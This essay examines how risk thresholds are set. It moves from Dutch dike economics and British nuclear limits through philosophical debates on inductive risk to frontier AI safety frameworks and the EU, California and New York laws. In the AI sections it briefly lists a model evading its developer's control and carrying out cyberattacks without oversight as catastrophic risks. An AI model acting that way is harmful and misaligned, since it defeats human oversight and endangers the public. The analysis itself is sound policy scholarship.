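An official who doubles the discount rate, δ, thus doubles the chance of a flood and lowers the dike by 23 centimetres. This makes δ a risk parameter as well as an accounting one. It also affects how much weight is given to harm to people not yet born. At 2 percent a year, damage a century from now has about a seventh of its full weight, and at 4 percent about a fiftieth. HSE notes that nuclear policy has avoided discounting harm to health in this way, and has instead aimed to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today.

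The assumptions in Van Dantzig's method are more explicit than those in any of the others, and anyone can recalculate the answer with a different δ or V. But the method can be applied without anyone's consent. It also gives poor or thinly populated areas lower dikes, because a flood there would cause smaller financial losses. Deaths affect the result only if somebody assigns them a monetary value and adds it to V.

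### Many deaths at once, and benefits for somebody else

A limit on individual risk works badly for disasters because it ignores how many people share the risk. The American cancer goal of about 1 in 500,000 a year would allow a reactor with 10,000 neighbours to cause one death every 50 years, and a reactor with a million neighbours to cause two every year. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000. The NRC's final goals leave out this adjustment. They also exclude sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk.

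HSE tried to set a separate limit for disasters by comparing the risks of other major hazards. The builders of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, had to keep the chance of water overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. Safety work at the industrial sites on Canvey Island had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk society would tolerate for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which society could choose not to use.

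In 1988 HSE had suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. In 1992 it replaced this with a limit for each plant, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and governments approve stations one at a time. A limit for each plant is practical but does not cap the total risk. If each plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident, 20 plants together have a chance of about 1 in 5,000, even though each is within its limit. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting the total first, though they had to guess how many ways to divide it. Neither approach covers risks from abroad, and HSE pointed out that some French reactors could contaminate southern England.

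Balancing costs can account for a large disaster if it is possible to put a price on it, by using a larger loss V in Van Dantzig's formula. But the formula treats one flood that destroys a province the same as a thousand floods that each do a thousandth of the damage, although the province might never recover from the single large flood. If the harm has no sensible upper limit, the optimal dike height h* has none either, and it then depends on whatever figure somebody picks for V.

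Who receives the benefit also matters. HSE gives the example of a dam that endangers the people just below it and supplies people far away. The dam would pass a cost-benefit test if the distant customers gained enough, even if the people below it got nothing. *Risk Within Reason*, by contrast, argues that spending on safety tends to become extravagant when the people at risk don't share the cost. A cap on individual risk prevents the problem in the dam example but can make the overspending worse.

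Dutch law now combines the two methods. Since 2017 it has aimed to ensure that by 2050 nobody behind a major dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, whatever their property is worth. The area in the last row of the table has a flood probability of 1 in 1,500. If a flood there would kill a tenth of the residents, each of them has a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying. This is above the limit, so the dike must rise by another 63 centimetres. That costs 63 million euros and prevents damage worth about 28 million. The remaining 35 million is the net cost to the country of giving these residents the same minimum protection as everyone else.

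## Can measurement be kept free of value judgements?

Dutch law can cap a resident's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 100,000, but an engineer still has to estimate the risk behind each dike. Separating the two jobs makes sense only if the engineer can estimate that risk without also deciding how much safety people should have. Many philosophers of science doubt that this is possible. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in the field towards giving moral and political values more influence in every phase of research. The main argument for this concerns *inductive risk*, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

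### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set aside some familiar points as too weak, including the fact that scientists choose which problems to study and have personal preferences like anyone else. An opponent can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science begins, and that good scientists keep their preferences out of it. Rudner's own argument is harder to avoid:

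1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, we need to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians also choose how sure to be when they test at the 5 percent level, accepting a false alarm in one out of 20 tests where there is nothing to find. Rudner also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that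 question.

### One test, three cut-offs

Suppose a laboratory tests batches of vaccine for live virus. Clean batches score 40 on average and contaminated ones 60. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and one batch in ten contains live virus. Let p be the probability that a particular batch is contaminated, F the cost of discarding a clean batch (a false alarm) and M the cost of releasing a contaminated one (a miss). Releasing the batch has an expected cost of pM, and discarding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Discarding is therefore the better choice when

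p > F / (F + M)

The laboratory can calculate p from the score, so the ratio of the two costs fixes the best cut-off:

| Cost of a miss | Discard if p exceeds | Cut-off score | Clean batches discarded | Contaminated batches released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 61 | 2% | 54% |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1% | 38 | 58% | 1.4% |

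The test is the same in every row. A cut-off of 61 would be reckless for a children's vaccine, and a cut-off of 38 would waste more than half of the good batches.

Facts affect the cut-off too. If only one batch in 100 contained live virus, the best cut-off in the last row would be 50 instead of 38. An outsider who knows only that a laboratory uses 50 can't tell whether it rarely sees contamination but worries about it a lot, or sees it often and worries less.

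### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but rejected the first step. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example was a polio vaccine that might go to children or to pet monkeys. In the example above, a batch that scores 50 has a 10 percent chance of contamination. A doctor who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm will discard the batch, while a vet who considers them equally bad will use it. If the laboratory only passes or fails the batch, its result will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because the vet then loses usable vaccine.

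Rudner had already considered this reply three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he admitted that the difficulties with his view "may be fatal", and counted Rudner's objection among the most serious.

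The objection has practical consequences. A batch that scores 35 has about a 0.6 percent chance of contamination if contaminated batches score 60 on average, as assumed, so the doctor releases it. If they really average 55, the chance is 1.7 percent and the doctor should discard it. The laboratory could give the two averages equal weight, which yields 1.1 percent, just above the doctor's cut-off, but then the choice of weights determines whether the doctor discards the batch.

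Jeffrey is right that a laboratory doesn't have to pass or fail the batch on everyone's behalf, but he doesn't show that it can calculate the probability without accepting anything in the process. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthens Rudner's answer by distinguishing private from public decisions, and concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers have to make value judgements. A scientist can privately remain undecided between 55 and 60, but has to accept something in order to publish a figure.

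### Rat livers and dioxin

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they report a result. Its examples come from animal studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant.

Researchers must first choose a method, including how strict a significance level to use. A strict level makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, in which case regulators do too little to protect public health. A lax level produces more false alarms, which lead to unnecessary rules that industry has to pay for. A larger study reduces both errors, but a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

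Reading the data takes judgement as well. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who worked for the paper industry couldn't agree, so they voted, and described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

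A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, while one who classes them all as malignant will raise false alarms. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because their errors would then tend to fall evenly on exposed and unexposed rats. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

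Finally, someone has to interpret the results. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. That may mean dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that the study was too small. With 50 rats in each group, a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in 100 has a 60 percent chance of causing no extra cancers. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that, like the United States, extrapolated the risk down to zero dose.

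This weakens Jeffrey's position further, because an official who receives only a final probability never learns about the borderline slides. For Douglas, values help only to decide how much evidence is enough. They can't replace evidence, and wanting a claim to be true is still a bad argument for it. Values also matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when an error would affect nobody outside the field.

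Douglas holds that scientists share everyone's duty to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes. But the argument shows only that somebody must weigh the two kinds of error, not that the scientist must. A regulator can fix the significance level and the default dose-response model in advance, though it can't supervise every decision at the microscope. Leaving these choices to individual scientists also has a drawback. *Values Bias and Replicability* argues that when scientists with different values choose different methods, their results become inconsistent.

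### Hedging the result

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues on democratic grounds that elected institutions should choose a society's goals, rather than a handful of experts who build their own values into their findings. Betz accepts that scientists who must give a definite answer under uncertainty also have to make value judgements, but denies that they must give definite answers. They can repeat the analysis with different models and significance levels and report the whole range of results. They can also state what follows from a given assumption, or say only that an outcome is possible.

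Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. For example, if scientists know only that a quantity will rise, they shouldn't give a figure for how much.

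Douglas anticipated this defence in a 2009 book. In a passage that Betz quotes, she argues that a scientist must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgement too. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening their claims until the claims are as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, at which point the remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

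Hedging would work well in several of Douglas's cases. The seven pathologists could have published all seven counts instead of voting, and toxicologists can calculate a dioxin limit under both models. But Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, object that scientists face a trade-off between saying more and avoiding error. Suppose a laboratory is unsure whether contaminated batches average 55 or 60. It can report that the batch that scores 35 has a 0.6 to 1.7 percent chance of being contaminated. If it also allows for an average of 50, the top of the range rises to 3.9 percent. Allowing for 41 raises it to more than 9 percent, almost the 10 percent that the doctor would have assumed without any test. Somebody has to decide which possibilities to leave out, and that decision carries the same two risks as any other cut-off. Betz shows that scientists can avoid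 many value judgements, but not that they can avoid all of them and still be useful.

### Where values enter a safety model

A few parts of a safety model deserve particular suspicion, because a choice about values can easily pass for a technical detail there:

- The unit of harm: if cars travelling at 80 km/h and aircraft at 800 km/h kill equal numbers per passenger-hour, the aircraft are ten times safer per kilometre. Some harms may not count at all. Neighbours of a hazardous-waste incinerator in Ohio feared that it would encourage industry to produce more waste, which the risk assessments never covered, according to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a report from 1996.
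- The baseline: the US government studied possible leaks from a proposed store for nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. As the National Academies pointed out, nobody had fully assessed the alternative of leaving the waste where it was for several more decades.
- Averaging over people: an average can hide a high risk to a few people, such as those living at a reactor's fence. When California ranked its environmental risks in the 1990s, a committee formed at the request of participants persuaded the project to pay more attention to who bears them.
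- The treatment of uncertainty: if none of 50 rats develops a tumour, an assessor can enter the risk as zero or as the highest rate compatible with the result, which is about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.
- Built-in conservatism: engineers who are unsure how a new alloy will behave make the part stronger than they expect to need, and their budget largely determines how much stronger, as Weinberg noted in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Such margins multiply. If five inputs are each too cautious by a factor of two, the result is too cautious by a factor of 32.

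A regulator can settle most of these points in advance if someone notices them. Conservatism is the hardest to control because it may be spread over many small engineering decisions.

### Questions that science can't answer

Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, raised a different problem. Some factual questions sound scientific, but science cannot answer them. He called these "trans-scientific". One was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit for the public at the time, would raise the rate by half a percent. Testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence and 195 million at 60 percent. Even for this factual question, the choice of confidence level changes the size of the experiment about fortyfold.

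Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can combine the failure rates of the parts to estimate it at about 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way to fail. Testing the figure would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which should produce only one accident.

Weinberg also counted two other kinds of question as trans-scientific: how a particular person will behave, and which research is most worthwhile. This makes the category rather broad. A letter to the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called for separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. This matters to regulators because waiting for more research makes sense only in the second case.

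Weinberg wanted scientists to answer what they could, say clearly where their knowledge ended, and leave the rest to formal hearings and politics. In a hearing, each side can cross-examine the other's experts, which puts pressure on them to admit what they don't know. Engineers can also make an unanswered question less important. By 1972 they could build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original standards allowed, so the exact effect of radiation at the old limit mattered less.

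His proposal assumes that scientists can find the boundary, although he admitted that experts often disagree about where it is. Douglas's slides are a harder case, because a pathologist crosses that boundary each time they classify a borderline growth.

### Policy presented as science

Scientists may also have reasons to hide the boundary between science and policy. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) accused American agencies of a "science charade", in which they exaggerated the role of science in their standards to avoid accountability for policy choices.

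An agency that regulates a toxic chemical first turns a vague legal phrase, such as "unreasonable risk", into a number. It might decide that the chemical should harm no more than one person in a million. The agency makes this policy choice openly, so anyone can dispute it. To find the concentration that produces that risk, the agency then has to assume a dose-response curve for doses too low to test. It pretends that the resulting concentration is a scientific finding.

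Wagner distinguishes unintentional charades from intentional and premeditated ones, but she argues that political pressure, the courts and the agencies' own structure all reward the practice. The European Commission's defence of its first on-road limit for diesel cars fits her description well. The Commission defended the limit as an allowance for measurement error, although more than half of the allowance had another purpose.

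Wagner argues that the charade shuts the public out and slows regulation, because experts go on debating science that can't settle the question. By 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that science-based laws called for. Congress increasingly turned to limits based on what technology could achieve, which agencies issued about three times as fast. Wagner blames the charade only partly for the slow pace, which has other possible causes.

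Wagner proposes legally requiring agencies to separate science from policy in their explanations, with courts checking that they have done so accurately. Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, called her article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members had an interest in challenging the science behind regulations. The remedy has a weakness, because Wagner herself says that usually only experts can see where the science ends, and judges aren't experts. Still, a court can more easily check whether an agency has disclosed an assumption than whether the assumption is right.

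### Alternating analysis with deliberation

*Understanding Risk* proposed involving the public earlier. The National Research Council had asked a committee how to translate scientific findings into a form that officials and citizens could use. The committee answered that translating the findings at the end was too late, and it rejected the 1983 committee's view of risk characterization as a summary of finished work.

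The committee concluded that getting the science right is not enough without also "getting the right science", and its example was again dioxin. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment that ran to 2,000 pages and left the dose-response dispute unresolved. Even settling that dispute would have been of limited use to a town deciding whether to accept an incinerator, because dioxin is only one of many chemicals involved and cancer is only one of many harms. Residents may care more about whether they already live among too many toxic sites.

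It therefore recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Officials, scientists and the people affected first discuss what the problem is and which options and outcomes to study. Analysts then gather information, and the participants use it to revise the questions before the next round of analysis. The National Academies found that judgements enter at each of these stages and when someone combines the results. One of the committee's sources also wanted agencies to let affected groups, as well as technical experts, take part in developing models.

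The committee expected most decisions to need little of this, and reserved the full process for a few important and contentious ones. It acknowledged legitimate concerns about practicality, including the cost of studying social and ecological effects as well as health. Evidence that the process works was also limited, because many of the examples had not been carefully evaluated and there was no clear definition of success. In one of the more impressive cases, more than 100 scientists worked on water management around the Everglades in Florida and produced options that nobody had considered. But because the participants were scientists, this is better evidence for starting with the decision than for consulting the public.

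Measurement can stay separate from value judgements even when residents deliberate. They can choose which harms an assessor counts, such as tumours, and leave the counting to the assessor. The risk comes in later rounds, when a group that dislikes the first results can press for a different question. Participants should be free to change the question, but they should record the change and keep the earlier results visible.

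### Disclosing the choices

In practice, critics and defenders of value-free science want similar things from scientists. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made. Betz notes that Douglas's 2009 book also recommends making results conditional on stated value assumptions. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a version of the value-free ideal under which scientists need only avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible".

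A weaker kind of separation is therefore still possible. Whoever does the measuring lists the choices that affect the result and recalculates it under the main alternatives. The authority then decides what is acceptable. The vaccine laboratory would report the score, the assumed rate of contamination, and the probability under each plausible average for contaminated batches, and the authority would pass or fail the batch.

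Even this is difficult to do fully. If each of the 38 judgements on the 1983 committee's list had only two options, there would be about 275 billion combinations. Assessors can report a handful at most, and their selection affects how uncertain the result appears. They also can't disclose choices they don't know they made. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but argues that an ideal can still guide people who fall short of it.

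Some critics also object that careful reporting may do harm, because officials will ignore heavily qualified advice or make worse decisions with it. Betz fairly replies that these critics offer no detailed empirical evidence, but the worry is reasonable. If a report gives a hundredfold range, an industry will quote one end and its opponents the other, and an official can pick whichever figure supports a decision already made.

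Uniform guidelines like those the 1983 committee proposed would limit this, and assessors could show a few alternatives alongside the default result. Most readers will still use only the default, so the authority has to approve the guidelines as well as the limit.

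## Who sets the thresholds for frontier AI today?

A regulator of toxic chemicals can approve both the final limit and the guidelines that its assessors follow. In frontier AI, the company that builds a model usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. New laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to write these choices down but mostly still let them decide.

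### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold, which differ in how closely they track harm and how easily anyone can check them.

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can forecast that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The researchers would use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

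Capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, and evaluators can test for it. A capability threshold might be the ability to break into well-protected computers without human help. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

One argument for risk thresholds is that, like any limit fixed in advance, they leave less room for motivated reasoning once a model is ready to sell. A common measure of risk also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, instead of guarding heavily against a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber one. Risk thresholds don't prescribe particular safeguards, so they don't lock in one that may turn out to be wrong.

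The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company that must keep its estimated risk under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Someone must also make value judgments about which scenarios count, how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards matters, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. The benefits are hard to separate from the harms because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

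Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, and a risk model estimates that 50 criminal groups would try to use an AI model for such an attack. An AI model that finds software flaws but needs an expert to exploit them raises each group's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. This adds about half a point in total, which is within the limit. An AI model that carries out the whole attack raises each group's chance by 0.1 points, which adds about five points in total. The capability threshold belongs somewhere between the two, and the developer may release the second AI model only with safeguards that remove at least four-fifths of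 the added risk.

Evaluators can then test for the capability without estimating a probability. But if 500 groups would try instead of 50, even the weaker model adds about five points, and the capability threshold is much too high. Whoever estimates the number of groups can move the capability threshold without changing the regulator's figure, just as a toxicologist can by picking a different dose-response curve. This is one reason to follow the researchers' advice that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

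### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. They were expected to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but the commitments gave no government a veto.

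Governments at the same summit also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk. Companies moved faster, and by the end of 2025 twelve developers had each published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It is often unclear what level of risk the capability thresholds in these frameworks imply.

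### Cyber misuse in three frameworks

The frameworks of three leading developers treat the same danger very differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the July 2026 version of a policy the company first issued in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, though the company has said it will revise it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which came out in September 2025.

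| Company | Version | Threshold for cyber misuse | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 | None in this policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | 2 | Two levels, High and Critical | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | One level, for help with high-impact attacks | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at this level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

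*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and pointed out that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. The review also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than a year and a half later.

That model was Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that it might have reached the Critical level. The company was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.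 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released it with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold seems to have affected what OpenAI did, although the security incident makes it hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. Crossing the highest level did not stop the release, and the framework allowed release if the safeguards were good enough. But the framework left OpenAI to judge whether they were, and OpenAI had also written the threshold and run the evaluations.

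Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a statement of risk. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The previous version referred to cutting the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Expected harm is more relevant, but the old wording would be easier for an outsider to check because the new version gives no figure for "severe".

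The table of thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber misuse. Anthropic covers cyber misuse in a separate document, published to comply with California's law, which Anthropic says sorts capabilities into tiers. A reader who looked only at the scaling policy could wrongly conclude that the company had no cyber thresholds. The documents also use different ideas of catastrophe. The scaling policy concerns the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, while California's legal definition includes a single cyberattack that does just over $1 billion of damage.

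### How revisions change a threshold

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to track because it keeps a public log of them.

Anthropic's 2023 policy named evaluations in advance and called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that testing would catch a model well before it became dangerous. In October 2024 the company dropped both. It said its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and the science couldn't support a precise buffer. Instead, it required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after completing one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

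Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 edition, the company could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet the recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. In exchange, it added published safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

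Small edits to a threshold can matter too. A model crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in developers' resources, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

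In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this test is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays constant or slows. For example, a chip shortage might cut progress to a quarter of its old rate, and AI tools might then quadruple it, leaving the pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that the trend may well continue at the same speed in that case, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. That is reasonable, but the result now depends on the supply of chips as well as on the model, and Anthropic admits that it has found this threshold hard to turn into a working test.

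Outsiders can debate the change because Anthropic recorded it and gave a reason. That is better than what most AI companies do, but keeping a log can't prevent a company from loosening a threshold when a new model is about to cross it.

### Risk compared with what?

Several companies now consider *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Anthropic uses the term for the argument that its models are less of a concern given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

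The comparison makes sense for some decisions. If criminals can already download an equally capable model for free, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. But each release can raise the baseline used to judge the next one. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent, and every developer may release a model that raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current value. After ten releases, each exactly at the limit, the chance is about 2.6 percent, even though every developer has followed the rule. If the cap were instead fixed at 1.1 percent, a tenth above the original figure, the second release would exceed it.

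Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is fixed, comparing a team using the model with one that has only the best AI of 2023. But Anthropic may base its decision to go ahead with a model partly on what competitors are doing. If that argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These checks are useful, but none of them limits total risk.

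Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of acceptance criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or measures a particular risk. They warn that emerging practices in frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. A moving baseline looks like a good example, since a British nuclear operator can't exceed the tolerable limit on the grounds that another plant is worse. They also note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and a company can hardly set a limit for a scenario it hasn't considered.

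### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

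Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company could reach 54 percent just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

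No company scored even 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders can't see that tolerance, so they can't tell when it changes.

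These scores measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI's own staff partly developed the ideal framework behind the criteria, and another group might weight it differently. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since it was scored. Still, the low marks for risk tolerance probably don't depend much on the weights, because anyone can check these documents for a number.

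### What the laws fix

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Their measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk, but the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

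Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. The Code therefore specifies the form of the threshold but not its value, as the IEEE standard does for automated cars. A template by METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, therefore has a section on risk acceptance for each developer to fill in.

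Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore reject a developer's judgment of acceptable risk in a particular case. Such decisions might eventually establish a public limit, but developers would learn what it was only after exceeding it.

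California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its fullest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

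- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, and this definition sets only the severity, because "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 100,000. The law also does not ban models that pose such a risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their capability thresholds. They must then follow that framework, including for models they use only internally.

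The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what would count as a company violating its own framework. A company risks a fine if it adopts a strict threshold and misses it, but complies with the law if it adopts a loose one and keeps to it, and vague wording is the safest choice. Much will depend on how officials apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

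New York's legislature went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Once the law takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

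### Why companies keep the role

Anthropic's main reason for not binding itself to a fixed level of safety is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic has limited the argument somewhat by promising to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

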